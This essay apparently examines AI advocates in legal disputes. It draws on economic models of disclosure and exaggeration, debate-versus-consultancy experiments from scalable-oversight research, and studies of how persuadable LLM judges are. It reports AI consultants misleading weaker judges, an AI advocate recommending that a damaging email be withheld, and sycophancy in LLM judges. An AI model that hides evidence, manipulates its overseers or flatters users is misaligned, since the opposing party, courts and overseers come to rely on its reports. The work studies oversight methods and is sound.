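Suppose the landlord has an email in which the cleaner mentions that the carpet was already stained. The email would help the tenant, who has never seen it. Milgrom and Roberts' argument for a trusting judge fails here, because the party that wants the fact known can't reveal it. A suspicious judge could still hold the silence against the landlord, but only if the judge has some reason to think the email exists.

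An AI advocate can help the tenant notice missing evidence. If the cleaner's invoice mentions an earlier message that nobody has produced, a model that compares every document will probably spot the gap and draft a request for the message. But in an English small claim, the landlord normally has to share only the documents they rely on, and their own AI advocate can find the damaging email and recommend leaving it out. Having AI advocates on both sides therefore eases this problem when someone can compel the landlord to hand over unfavourable documents, but may make it slightly worse when nobody can.

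Facts can also stay hidden because presenting them costs too much. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models parties who know the right award and decide whether to pay to testify. Both stay silent when the right award is close to what the judge already expects. If the judge expects to return £350 to the tenant and preparing evidence costs £100, neither side will testify when the right sum is between £250 and £450. If an AI advocate cuts that cost to £20, they stay silent only between £330 and £370, so the judge makes smaller mistakes.

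When disclosing evidence costs money, a judge can even learn less from two opposed parties than from one. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when people start with different beliefs, each expects further evidence to bring the others closer to their own view. A party that expects its opponent to inform the judge therefore has less reason to pay for its own disclosure. Cheap AI advocates should reduce this problem too, because staying silent saves little. The result reverses when hiding or faking evidence costs money instead. Each side's openness then encourages the other's, which is a reason to keep deception expensive.

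### Evidence that is cheap to fake

AI also makes deception cheaper. *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2007) offers a model for working out the consequences, in which both parties know the right award and can exaggerate at a cost that rises with the square of the exaggeration. An expert witness, for example, may charge much more for a very slanted report than for a slightly slanted one.

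Suppose a claim is really worth $10,000, and exaggerating by $1,000 costs $250 while exaggerating by $2,000 costs $1,000. If the judge hears only the claimant, each extra dollar claimed adds a dollar to the award, so the claimant does best by exaggerating by $2,000. The judge expects this and subtracts $2,000. If the judge hears both parties and averages their figures, each extra dollar of exaggeration moves the award by only 50 cents, so each party exaggerates by $1,000. The next table adds two cases in which AI makes exaggeration cost a quarter as much.

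| Situation | Claimant's figure | Defendant's figure | Total spent on exaggeration | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge hears only the claimant | $12,000 | none | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Judge hears both | $11,000 | $9,000 | $500 | $10,000 |
| Both, exaggeration four times cheaper for both | $14,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Both, four times cheaper for the claimant only | $14,000 | $9,000 | $1,250 | $11,500 |

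Hearing both sides halves the total spent on exaggeration but doubles any fixed cost of preparing a case. When AI makes exaggeration cheaper for both sides, the judge still reaches the right award, but each side exaggerates four times as much, which moves their accounts much further apart, and spends four times as much on it. Spending rises even though any given exaggeration is cheaper, because the cost grows with the square of the exaggeration's size.

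The last row assumes that the judge doesn't know about the claimant's AI advocate. Emons and Fluet's judge can correct for exaggeration only because everyone knows how easily each party can exaggerate. A judge who heard only the claimant would do even worse. The claimant would ask for $18,000, the judge would subtract the usual $2,000, and the award would be $6,000 too high. An opponent therefore protects the judge when exaggerating is easier than the judge expects, and an equally well-equipped opponent protects the judge best.

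But easier exaggeration also magnifies small differences between the parties. If the claimant exaggerates 10% more than the defendant, the award is $50 too high when exaggerations are around $1,000 and $200 too high when they are around $4,000. And if nothing deters exaggeration, a party's figure contains no information.

Letting the parties respond in turn might help. Emons and Fluet describe an equilibrium in which the claimant speaks first and tells the truth, because any exaggeration would provoke the defendant to exaggerate in the other direction. AI advocates make such exchanges more practical because they can reply within minutes. But there is also an equilibrium in which both parties exaggerate, and the model doesn't guarantee that they will choose the honest one.

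Forged documents are a more serious threat. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, argues that evidence can influence behaviour even if it can be faked, as long as how hard it is to produce depends on what the person really did. A dated photograph of a clean carpet used to meet this test quite well, because a tenant who had left the carpet clean could take one in seconds, while a tenant who had ruined it needed skill with editing software. With an image generator, both can produce the photograph with almost no effort, so it no longer helps a judge tell them apart.

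The landlord's AI advocate might catch the forgery by comparing the photograph with the inventory or examining the file's data. But a good enough forgery will pass these tests, and a landlord could also cast doubt on a real photograph by suggesting it was forged. AI advocates on both sides therefore probably make this condition harder to meet overall. They do less harm where the judge can check the evidence with someone outside the dispute, such as the bank that processed a payment.

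### A judge with too little time

In the models so far, the judge takes in whatever the parties produce. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, consider a judge who has all the evidence but struggles to tell which side explains it better. Each party proposes an interpretation of the evidence. A more extreme interpretation fits the evidence less well but brings the party more money if the judge chooses it.

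If the judge always recognises which interpretation fits better, both parties have to propose the most likely one, because an exaggerated one would lose to a more sensible rival. But if the judge sometimes makes mistakes, an extreme interpretation has a chance of winning. Each side's chance follows the version of the contest model that raises effort to a power, except that the fit of its interpretation replaces effort and the power measures how well the judge can tell the two interpretations apart. If side 1's interpretation fits twice as well, it wins half the time when the power is 0 and 97% of the time when it is 5. Froeb and colleagues find that these errors can bias the average decision towards the party with the more extreme and less likely interpretation. The bias shrinks as the judge gets better at comparing interpretations and as the amount of evidence grows.

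AI advocates can supply more evidence, but a judge who receives ten times the pages in the same working day has less time to assess each one. They can also make a weak interpretation look as orderly as a strong one. An opposing AI advocate can direct the judge to the one page that contradicts the weak interpretation, which saves time if the judge can trust the reference. Without limits on length or help with the reading, two AI advocates will probably make the judge's task harder.

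If a judge who can't read everything sets the same limit for both sides, the judge loses the information in the volume of evidence and has to rely on the strength of each side's best items instead. Suppose the plaintiff has 400 favourable facts to report and the defendant has 600. A judge who reads 50 from each side sees an even dispute and awards the plaintiff 50%, although the right answer is 40%. A judge who reads a random tenth of all the facts sees about 40 for the plaintiff and 60 for the defendant.

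Judges already skip some of what they receive. Emons and Fluet report that overloaded Italian judges tend not to read all the evidence, and that a judge in the airline Swissair's bankruptcy proceedings admitted not reading all of a complex credit contract. They also find that skipping material can reduce exaggeration. If a judge reads the parties' reports only half the time, and the parties can't predict when, they gain half as much from exaggerating. In the $10,000 example with the original costs, each party would exaggerate by $500 instead of $1,000, and the total spent on exaggeration would fall from $500 to $125. But whenever the judge doesn't read the reports, the award is the judge's initial guess.

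### Facts that neither side can reach

Rivalry between the parties can't reveal a fact that neither has. In a dispute over a carpet, for example, nobody may have photographed it, or the only witness may be a neighbour who has moved away. AI advocates help a little by finding records that people wouldn't have thought of, such as an old letting advertisement with a picture of the living room. They help more when a party has the fact but doesn't know that it matters. A tenant may not realise that the carpet's age affects how much the landlord can deduct from the deposit, and an AI advocate can ask how old it was.

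When no record exists, an AI advocate may fill the gap with a plausible inference. If both advocates do this, the judge will have two plausible inferences and may mistake a well-argued guess for evidence.

There are also facts that both parties want to hide. If the landlord took part of the rent in cash to avoid tax, and the tenant got a discount for agreeing, neither will mention it, even if it explains why the deposit was so large. Milgrom and Roberts' argument requires someone who gains from each correction, and here nobody does. Giving both sides AI advocates doesn't change this, because each works for a client who prefers silence. The judge will learn about the cash only by asking questions neither party wanted to raise.

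## Does the better case win, or the better AI advocate?

Experiments can measure how a judge responds to argument, which economists have to assume in their models. Measuring this is easiest with questions that have a known answer, because researchers can count how often the judge gets them right.

Most of these experiments come from AI safety research, which studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues alone and the judge can question it. They normally make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate resembles a dispute in which both sides have AI advocates,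 and consultancy resembles one in which only one side does.

### Two advocates or one?

In the early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debates between more persuasive large language models (LLMs) led to more truthful answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) then tested AI judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, coding and logic, and found that debate beat consultancy on all of them.

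That comparison favors debate, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because a consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. A harder test is whether judges do better with a debate than with no help. They did when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked. When the judge could see everything, debate helped a little or not at all. So most of the benefit seems to come from giving the judge new evidence, and much less from arguing about evidence the judge already has.

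Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. Judges believed the consultant just as readily when it had chosen the wrong answer. Adding an opponent made judges much better at spotting wrong choices but slightly worse at accepting right ones. Earlier experiments with human judges suggest one reason. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of those judges' errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

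People also bring their own beliefs to a dispute. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited as judges 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges decided whether claims were true, such as that cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They answered first alone, then again after three rounds with either two opposing AI advisers or one. All the advisers ran on GPT-4o.

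| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were right about 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. The difference was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, and the second figure could be due to chance. Debate improved both groups by about seven points. The gap between the groups came from the single adviser, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

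A single adviser was persuasive whether or not it was right. It changed the judge's mind 75% of the time when it argued for the truth against a judge who had started out wrong, and 51% of the time when it argued for a falsehood against a judge who had started out right.

One weakness of the comparison is that the debate judges were more practised and perhaps better at weighing arguments. They had already done the single-adviser sessions, and Rahman and colleagues invited only 51 of the 68 judges back for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Before hearing any arguments, though, they knew barely more than the others. The later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change and reports an overall lead for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

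*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) avoided the selection problem by showing each judge only one exchange. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know about, and about half the judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

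The debate group had started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may be a return to the average. But a second group, who read debates before discussing them, improved by a similar amount, from 52% to 63%, though this gain wasn't statistically significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. The discussion afterwards added nothing. Having several judges each read the debate and then vote worked better, and accuracy rose from 43% to 62.5%.

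People can evidently learn something from two opposed AI advocates that they don't learn from one. They still get roughly 30% to 40% of cases wrong, on questions an expert could answer.

### When does an opponent's criticism help?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate works. A strong model solved a coding or logic problem, a second copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. An expanded version, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds mathematics problems.

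Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations of models and subjects. The judge's accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points in logic, by 8 points in code for one pair of models, and by 2.5 and 5 points in mathematics for two pairs. Debate made no clear difference in the other three combinations. Accuracy improved mainly because judges rejected wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted.

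In the original experiments, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising a correct solution and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. One of the weaker judges had worked through the problem in 82% of its correct verdicts after hearing only the solver, but in 31% after hearing a critic too. It seems to have treated the disagreement as conflicting testimony and stopped trying to solve the problem. Elasky and colleagues call this a capability threshold, but they tested too few pairs of models to say exactly what the weaker judges lacked.

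Almost all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message, and more rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In 94% to 99% of the cases where debate helped, judges who read only the solution and the first criticism reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate.

Sometimes an opponent did no more than undo the damage from a one-sided defence. In mathematics, one judge that saw only the proposed solution scored 0.750 on a scale that gives equal weight to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. A longer defence of the solution reduced the score to 0.682, and a full debate raised it back to 0.746, about the same as with the solution alone.

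These critics were not advocates in the legal sense, because they could agree with the solution. A reader of the post objected that this made the experiment a test of an assisted grader rather than of adversarial debate. If a critic is free to agree, its disagreement is itself a sign of an error, and a judge can do well by following it. Elasky and colleagues suspect that their judges often did this, since the judges performed much worse when the critic was wrong (although those questions were probably harder as well). A landlord's AI advocate will dispute the tenant's claim whether it is good or bad, so the judge can learn only from the advocate's reasons, and only if the judge can check them.

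*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure in which two AI models start with different answers to an expert-level question, look for the exact point on which they disagree, and may adopt each other's answer. Weaker AI judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this procedure, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

This can help a weak judge by leaving fewer disputes to decide. Suppose the judge can't tell a good argument from a bad one and picks the right side half the time. After a debate, accuracy is 50%. If the two models instead agree on the right answer in 40% of cases, agree on the wrong answer in 15% and stay divided in 45%, the judge still guesses, but only in the divided cases, so accuracy is 40% + 0.5 × 45% = 62.5%.

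Jiang and colleagues assume that both models work toward the truth. An AI advocate represents a client who may lose money if the advocate concedes, so it will probably concede only points that don't hurt the client or that it is sure to lose. These concessions could still save a judge time, but they won't produce the same gains.

### What happens as the advocates get stronger?

In these experiments, the two debaters were usually copies of the same model. A 2026 experiment with images varied the strength of the advocates more precisely. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only 4 of a picture's 36 squares. In consultancy, one agent named what the picture showed and chose all four squares. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four and tried to make the judge doubt the first agent's answer.

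The researchers adjusted the agents' strength by turning them into quantilizers, which rank their options and pick at random from the best ones. An agent that picks from the best 1% is a strong player, while one that picks from all its options is choosing at random.

As a lone agent became stronger, it named the right answer less often, because it got better at finding the rare squares that fooled the judge. Its accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. With an opponent of equal strength, accuracy hardly fell. But debate was never more than three percentage points more accurate than a simple baseline that used no advocates and averaged the judge's opinion over every possible choice of four squares.

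The opponent therefore seems to have protected a naive judge from manipulation without teaching it much. When the researchers trained the judge on the squares the agents chose, so that it learned to allow for their motives, debate lost its advantage over consultancy.

A stronger opponent made the first agent's answer slightly more accurate, because false answers became harder to defend. But it made the judge's own reading of the picture less accurate, because the first agent was usually right and the opponent chose squares that obscured the correct answer.

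The analogy with legal disputes is loose. The agents chose evidence but gave no reasons, and a few random squares of a picture usually reveal much more about the whole than a few random pages of a contract do. Legal advocates might therefore add more than these agents did.

### Hard legal questions

Many legal disputes depend on questions with no agreed answer, so researchers can't count correct decisions. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) instead measured how much the decision depended on who wrote the arguments.

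Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Experienced judges had disagreed about these cases after hearing good lawyers, so the legal questions were probably hard. Four AI advocates (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) then wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. In each trial, an AI judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument from each party, written by two different advocates. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 models or settings as judges and ran 24,000 trials.

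Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so having the better case could not give it an advantage overall. If a judge ignored the quality of the arguments, every advocate would win about half the time. Persuadability is the distance from that half. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of their n trials against each other, it equals

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, persuadability is (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25. It ranges from 0, when both advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins.

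Doubling this number gives a minimum for the share of decisions that depend on the advocate. Imagine that 50 of 100 cases go to whichever party has the stronger advocate, and the other 50 go to the same party regardless. The stronger advocate wins the first 50 and, on average, half of the rest, which makes 75. A persuadability of 0.25 therefore means that at least half the decisions would change if the parties swapped advocates. (The true share is higher if some decisions would change in the weaker advocate's favour.)

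All 20 judges were persuadable to some extent. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge, averaged over all pairs of advocates. These win rates imply that swapping the advocates would have changed at least 16% to 42% of the decisions. The strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, beat the weakest, GPT-4o, in 63% to over 90% of trials. The gap between Claude and Gemini, which argue about equally well, was usually the smallest.

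### Is a judge who is hard to persuade a good judge?

A low score can mean either that a judge has reasoned through the question and isn't swayed by polish, or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and is close to guessing. To tell these apart, Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, which should make no legal difference. In the other, they asked each judge to decide without any arguments, then gave it only an argument for the side it had decided against. The table shows the results for six of the judges.

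| AI judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Decision changes when the order is reversed | Decision changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Magistral Small | 72% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5 nano | 63% | 58% | 82% |

(The first three are at their higher reasoning settings and GPT-5 nano at its lowest. The last two columns for Gemini use version 3.1.)

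GPT-5 nano is the least reliable judge in the second column, although it looks like the most independent in the first. Reversing the order changed 58% of its decisions, slightly more than the 50% expected from random choices. Most one-sided arguments also swayed it. Two opposed arguments probably swayed it about equally, so neither advocate gained much of an advantage.

GPT-5.1 and Magistral Small have the same score in the first column, apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.1 usually kept its view when it was shown only the other side, while Magistral Small nearly always abandoned it. A court that compared the two models only by persuadability would miss this difference.

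The one-sided test also shows how much more stable a judge's decisions can be when there is an opponent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of trials when it read an argument for the other side, but in 55% when a user made the same argument in reply to its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. A model that hears from two opposing parties has no single user to agree with.

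### Better law, better style or more arguments?

A judge should be persuaded by an advocate that finds a legal point the other missed, so persuadability isn't necessarily a fault. It becomes one when an advocate wins because it writes better sentences, since the decision then depends less on the merits.

Suttle and Lillis tested this by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments the lawyers made in the real case. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue with the summary against a copy of itself without it. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, but by modest margins, with win rates from 51% to 68%. The summary helped GPT-4o more, which suggests that GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, had been missing points of law. But knowing the arguments fell far short of closing the gap between the two models, so much of that gap is probably due to presentation, or skill in developing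 a point.

Most judges were also more persuadable in American cases than in Irish ones. AI models know more American law, which gives a good advocate more to use, and Suttle and Lillis see the difference as a sign that legal content matters. But the difference was statistically significant in only about a third of the comparisons, and with five cases from each country, it could reflect the particular cases rather than the law.

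Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair written for the same side of the same case, and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, barely more than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. Because the graduates disagreed so often, their ratings are only weak evidence that AI judges respond to something lawyers don't value.

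The judges did not generally favour the advocate who made more arguments. Five of the 20 significantly favoured the one who made more, and all five were smaller or weaker models, including all four versions of Qwen. Three judges, Gemini 3 Pro at both settings and GPT-5.1 at its lower setting, significantly favoured the one who made fewer. Every submission had the same 300-word limit, so advocates who made more arguments had less space for each. The experiment did not test what happens when one side files far more text than the other.

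Arguments based mainly on the wording of the law did better than those based on its purpose. This finding may not be useful as advice, since advocates may argue from a law's purpose only when its wording is against their client.

### How far do these results apply to real courts?

The study had no human judges, so nobody knows whether AI judges are unusually persuadable. The New Jersey arbitration cases allow a rough comparison. When only one side had a lawyer, that side won 76% of the time on average, which gives the human arbitrators a persuadability of 0.26. This is higher than the average score of any AI judge, but the comparison is unfair to the arbitrators. Having a lawyer instead of none may be a bigger advantage than having a better chatbot, and the lawyers weren't assigned at random.

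Suttle and Lillis also chose cases that had divided an appeal court, where persuasion should matter most. Most disputes don't divide judges this way, and a better advocate should change fewer decisions when the law and facts clearly favour one party. Other features of the design could exaggerate or hide the advocates' influence. The facts were fixed, so no advocate could win by finding a new document. The advocates also had to be honest about the facts. Neither could answer the other, so a weak argument could succeed even if one good reply would have defeated it.

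That last limit matters because a reply was what helped in the experiments on code and logic. In a real dispute, an opponent's first reply might remove some of the advantage of polish, but only if the weaker advocate could find the flaw.

### Equal and unequal AI advocates

The two kinds of experiment suggest that unequal advocates distort some issues in a dispute much more than others. In the deposit case, an invoice can prove the age of the carpet. A mediocre AI advocate only needs to notice the invoice and point to it. The judge can then check the date, and the landlord's more expensive model can't change it by writing a better argument. But whether a stain after three years counts as fair wear and tear is a matter of judgment. The judge has nothing to check those arguments against, so the better-written one may win.

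Suppose that 80 of 100 disputes depend on facts the judge can check and 20 on questions of judgment. If the parties' AI advocates differ as much as those in the legal experiment, and the judge is as persuadable as the most persuadable model in it, swapping the advocates would change at least eight of the 20 decisions. It might change few of the other 80 if the weaker advocate finds the decisive evidence and the judge checks it. In appeals, where the facts are usually settled and the argument is about law, swapping the advocates could change a much higher proportion of decisions.

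Giving both parties the same AI advocate removes this advantage. That is fairer than a contest between a free chatbot and the best one available, but it doesn't make decisions on hard questions more accurate. The decision can still depend on which argument the judge reads first, as it did in 11% to 58% of the trials with reversed order, though both parties are equally exposed to that luck.

The case for giving the second party an advocate should also get stronger as AI improves. In the image experiment, a lone agent misled the judge more as it became more capable, while adding an equally capable opponent kept the judge's accuracy roughly constant. If this holds for human judges, a landlord's AI advocate will be a greater danger to an unrepresented tenant in a few years than it is today, even if the tenant's and judge's abilities stay the same.

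Parties who already have AI advocates face the same prisoner's dilemma as the employers and unions in New Jersey, because each gains by upgrading but neither has an advantage once both have upgraded. The experiments on code and logic suggest that the judge may learn little from the exchange after the first good criticism, so the second party's upgrade could restore fairness without improving the decision.

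## Do judges who lead the inquiry do better?

In most of the models and experiments so far, the judge waits for the parties to speak. A judge who leads the inquiry can take the questions in a sensible order and stop once the answer is clear. AI advocates could strengthen the case for judge-led inquiry, because somebody has to keep the parties from arguing about everything, but they could also weaken it, because the parties can now find much more of the evidence themselves.

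### How a German civil court takes evidence

Germany became the standard example after the American law professor John Langbein published *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* in 1985. Langbein argued that German courts work better than American ones because judges, not lawyers, control the investigation of the facts. In a reply titled *The American Advantage* (1987), Gross accepted that German litigation is cheaper and quicker but doubted that anyone could show it was more accurate. Researchers rarely know who should have won a real case, and the two countries' courts hear different mixes of cases.

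A German civil case starts much like an American one. Each party's lawyer sets out the facts that support the client and names witnesses for the disputed ones. The judge then issues an order listing which witnesses the court will hear, on which facts and in what sequence. Kötz's *Civil Justice Systems in Europe and the United States* (2003) gives the example of a seller who sues for the price of some goods. The buyer replies that there was no contract, that the goods were defective and that the seller sued too late.

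In an American case, the lawyers have to prepare all three issues before the trial, because a jury can't go home for a month while they look for more evidence. A German judge can consider the time limit first. If the seller sued too late, nobody needs to hear a witness about the goods. Suppose each issue comes with 100 pages of evidence and the time limit has a 40% chance of ending the case. The judge then reads 100 pages for certain and the other 200 only 60% of the time, an average of 220 pages instead of 300.

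At the hearing, the judge asks the witness to tell the story without interruption, then asks questions. The lawyers can add their own questions but usually ask few, partly because a long list would imply that the judge had done a poor job. The judge also chooses the experts. Kötz has served as an expert for a court in Germany and for a party in London. He found it hard in London to resist joining the client's team and playing down doubts.

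A German civil judge can't call a witness whom neither party has named, or question a fact that neither disputes. Kötz therefore thinks "inquisitorial" is the wrong word for German civil procedure, although it fits criminal cases better. Because of these limits, a German civil judge would probably never learn about the cash rent in the earlier example either.

Bohlander, a German judge writing in the 1990s, was even more doubtful in *The German Advantage Revisited* that judges investigate much. A judge who started "digging" for evidence that nobody had mentioned might face a complaint of bias. But German law requires the judge to tell the parties about crucial gaps in their cases. Suppose a driver claims 25,000 marks for a damaged car and names witnesses to the accident but offers no evidence of the repair cost. The judge won't hear the witnesses, because the claim would fail without proof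 of the amount, but should normally give the driver a chance to provide that proof.

Appeal courts enforced this duty strictly. In one case, a witness told the judge that he knew nothing about the dispute, so the judge let him go and dismissed the claim. The appeal court reversed the decision, ruling that the judge should have asked him again. Lawyers came to rely on the judge to tell them what was missing, and Bohlander had never seen a lawyer search for evidence that the client didn't already know about. An AI advocate could take over much of this work by asking the driver for the repair bill before filing the claim.

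### A head start for the party in the right

Guerra, Maraki and colleagues (2022), in *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems*, model the judge's own evidence as a head start for the party in the right. In their example, a patient sues a doctor for damages of δ, and both spend money on the case. The judge's evidence counts as an extra amount, θ, spent by the party in the right, and the party with the higher total wins. A higher θ means a more inquisitorial procedure. This winning rule is harsher than the one in the contest model used earlier, in which the party that spends less still has a chance.

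Suppose the damages are 100, θ is 50 and the doctor was careless. The doctor will never spend more than 100 to avoid paying 100, so the patient can guarantee a win by spending just over 50, for a profit of almost 50. No fixed pair of amounts is stable, because one side could always do better by changing its own, so both sides have to be unpredictable. On average, the patient gains 50 from the lawsuit and the doctor loses 100. The damages only move money from one to the other, so the missing 50 is what they spent on the case. In general, total spending is

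δ − θ,

and the party in the right wins with probability

(1 + (θ/δ)²) / 2.

| Weight of the judge's evidence (θ) | Total spending | Chance that the party in the right wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 20 | 80 | 52% |
| 50 | 50 | 62.5% |
| 70 | 30 | 74.5% |

Raising θ from 0 to 50 halves spending and raises the rightful party's chance from 50% to 62.5%. But the 62.5% assumes that the judge's evidence always favours the rightful party. Suppose that at θ = 50 the evidence favours the wrong party in one case out of five, and both parties can see whom it favours. The rightful party wins only 0.8 × 62.5% + 0.2 × 37.5% = 57.5% of the time. Spending still falls to 50, so a court could look efficient even if its judges were often wrong. That spending figure also leaves out the cost of the judge's work.

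Cheap advocacy could undo much of the benefit. If AI makes argument four times cheaper and the judge investigates no more than before, θ, the amount a party must spend to outweigh the judge's evidence, falls from 50 to 12.5. Total spending rises from 50 to 87.5, and the rightful party's chance of winning falls to about 51%. The judge would need better tools too to keep the same influence.

Guerra and colleagues tested the model on 234 students in Switzerland, who played doctors and patients for money. θ was 20 in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one. Being careful cost the doctor between 20 and 90 and cut the chance of harm from 50% to 10%. In some rounds, the doctor and patient could settle before going to court.

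| Average result | Adversarial (θ = 20) | Inquisitorial (θ = 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's spending, when settlement was impossible | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Each side's spending, after settlement talks failed | 74.6 | 50.9 |
| Share of cases that settled | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| Share of doctors who were careful, when settlement was impossible | 44.6% | 56.0% |
| Share of doctors who were careful, when settlement was possible | 50.2% | 56.8% |

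The inquisitorial version reduced spending, but by much less than the model predicted. When settlement was impossible, each side should have spent 40 in the adversarial version and 15 in the inquisitorial one, a fall of over 60%. Spending actually fell by 24%. Players spent too much in both versions, and in the adversarial one the two sides together spent about 106 to fight over 100.

Fewer cases settled in the inquisitorial version. In the model, this is because the settlement range is as wide as the amount the parties would save by staying out of court. The saving is 80 when θ is 20 but only 30 when θ is 70, so the parties have less reason to avoid the cheaper trial. The difference in settlement rates was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after Guerra and colleagues controlled for the doctor's care and the players' experience.

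Settlements reflected the merits better in the inquisitorial version. Careless doctors who settled paid about the same in both versions (79.5 and 76.5), but careful doctors who settled paid 58.1 in the adversarial version and 37.6 in the inquisitorial one.

The evidence that inquisitorial procedure makes people more careful is weak. The 11-point difference when settlement was impossible was significant, but the 7-point difference when settlement was possible was not significant. The overall effect was no longer significant after controlling for the cost of care. Careful doctors did win more often in the inquisitorial version, but the experimenters had given them the larger head start. Testing whether a questioning judge finds the truth would require an experiment in which the judge investigates.

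### When the other side has a clue

In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000), a referee decided between two parties, and the one who deserved to lose knew a damaging fact. The referee stayed passive in the adversarial version and controlled the inquiry in the inquisitorial one, where the parties were little more than witnesses.

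According to Guerra and colleagues' summary of the results, the inquisitorial version revealed more and produced more accurate decisions when only the party in the wrong knew about the fact. When the party in the right had a clue to it, the adversarial version did better on both measures. A likely reason is that a party without a clue doesn't know what to ask, while a party with one has more to gain than the referee from following it up.

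AI advocates could make such clues much more common, since they can spot details like the cleaner's reference to a missing message. Suppose a questioning judge uncovers the hidden fact in 50% of disputes, while the opposing party uncovers it in 80% of disputes where it has noticed a clue and 20% of the rest. (These percentages are invented.) If the party notices a clue in 30% of disputes, adversarial procedure reveals the fact 38% of the time, less often than the judge would. If AI advocates raise that 30% to 70%, adversarial procedure reveals the fact 62% of the time, more often than the judge would.

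This seems the best argument that AI advocates strengthen the case for adversarial procedure, but it works only if the landlord has to hand over unfavourable records. Kötz thinks that the parties' lawyers search more thoroughly than a judge would, so he defends America's broad discovery rules in lawsuits used to police large companies. He finds those rules much harder to justify in an ordinary injury claim.

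A judge can use AI to search documents too. If that raised the judge's success rate from 50% to 70%, inquisitorial procedure would be ahead again. The experiment had human parties and a human referee, so it doesn't show whether the parties or the judge would gain more from the same software.

### What a judge can learn from silence

Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, makes a stronger claim for adversarial procedure. In Shin's model, it is better than inquisitorial procedure even if the arbitrator is as well informed, on average, as the two parties, because improving one party's information brings increasing returns.

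A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in 100 deposit disputes the carpet was new in 50 and old in 50. The landlord can prove its age 90% of the time and the tenant 10%, and each produces the proof only if it helps their case. Landlords then prove that 45 carpets were new, and tenants prove that five were old. In the other 50 disputes nobody proves anything, but 45 of those carpets were old, because a landlord with a new carpet would usually have proved it. A judge who understands this finds for the tenant whenever neither side offers proof, and is right in 95 of the 100 disputes.

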